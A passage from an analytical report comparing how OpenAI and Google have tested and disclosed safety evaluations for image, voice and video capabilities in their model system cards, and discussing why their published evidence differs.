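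Google includes the previous image model in its Elo ratings, so it compares picture quality between versions. It could do the same with safety scores, but it published no figures from the content tests in the Gemini 3 Pro Image and Omni Flash cards, for either the new model or an older one.

### Patterns by modality and year

OpenAI's published testing has become more thorough for images and less thorough for voice. For images, it relied on GPT-4o's results in March 2025, then tested two risk categories using images in September 2026. Its most thorough severe-risk test for voice was its first, the 2024 persuasion survey. It has published no comparable test for its far more capable 2026 voice models.

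This is largely because OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework's tracked risks in 2025 but kept biology. A developer that tests only for the risks on its list will test a modality less once the relevant risk is removed, however much the modality improves.

Image input is different because it is no longer an addition to OpenAI's main models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a short section on vision in its chapter on model safety, separate from the later chapter on severe risks. A model that can interpret pictures from its first release has no earlier text-only assessment to rely on, so its developer should include pictures in dangerous-capability tests from the beginning wherever they could help, such as in questions about failed experiments. Text-only tests would leave the same gap as before, and there would be no feature launch to draw attention to it.

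Live video is the least documented form of input in the table. OpenAI published no scores for it in 2024 and dropped the feature from its later voice models. Video output is hardly better documented, with one Google card that contains neither content scores nor a statement about severe risks.

OpenAI's explanations also became fuller over time, but not steadily. In 2023 it gave a one-sentence reason for inheriting GPT-4's results, in March 2025 it gave none, and in 2026 it went through the risk categories one by one for both pictures and voice. The GPT-Realtime-2 announcement came in May 2026, between the cards for Images 2.0 and GPT-Live-1, and has no such explanation, although both cards do. These are too few releases to establish a trend, and OpenAI is now rewriting its framework, which could end any trend there is.

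### Why the companies look different

On the published evidence, OpenAI has tested new modalities for severe risks more often than Google has. This may be partly because of how capable each company judged its models to be. OpenAI began testing images for biological risk after it started treating some of its text models as High in biology. Google had found that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached none of its thresholds. A company has more reason to reuse a text model's result for a new modality when that model is below the threshold. However, the two companies define their thresholds differently, so a lower rating at Google does not necessarily mean a less capable model.

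Differences in what developers disclosed could explain much of the rest. Google wrote that its content evaluations "were not limited to" the types it listed, and it made at least one set of severe-risk assessments that it never described. Like OpenAI, it may have had experts examine pictures from its image generators. If OpenAI had written its April 2026 card in Google's style, the public would have learned that Images 2.0 had safety filters and that OpenAI had a framework, but not that an expert had found pictures that might help a novice.

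OpenAI's own documents show how large this effect can be. GPT-Realtime-2 and GPT-Live-1 came out two months apart, and both are voice models that can reason and respond in real time. One has an announcement with a few sentences on safeguards, while the other has a card with scores for eight kinds of unsafe answer, an account of outside testing and reasons for each category of severe risk. If the models had come from different companies, readers would probably conclude that only one of the companies was careful.

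Incomplete disclosure does not explain every missing evaluation. OpenAI stated explicitly in March 2025 that image output had triggered no new severe-risk evaluations. For Gemini Omni Flash, however, outsiders do not know whether Google tested the model, relied on an earlier result or decided that its framework did not apply.

Publishing more can also make a company look worse. OpenAI's report that some pictures might help a novice is the most worrying biological finding in the table, and it is there because OpenAI looked for such pictures and published what it found. A developer that never asked an expert, or kept the expert's answer private, would have an emptier row and might seem to have a safer product.
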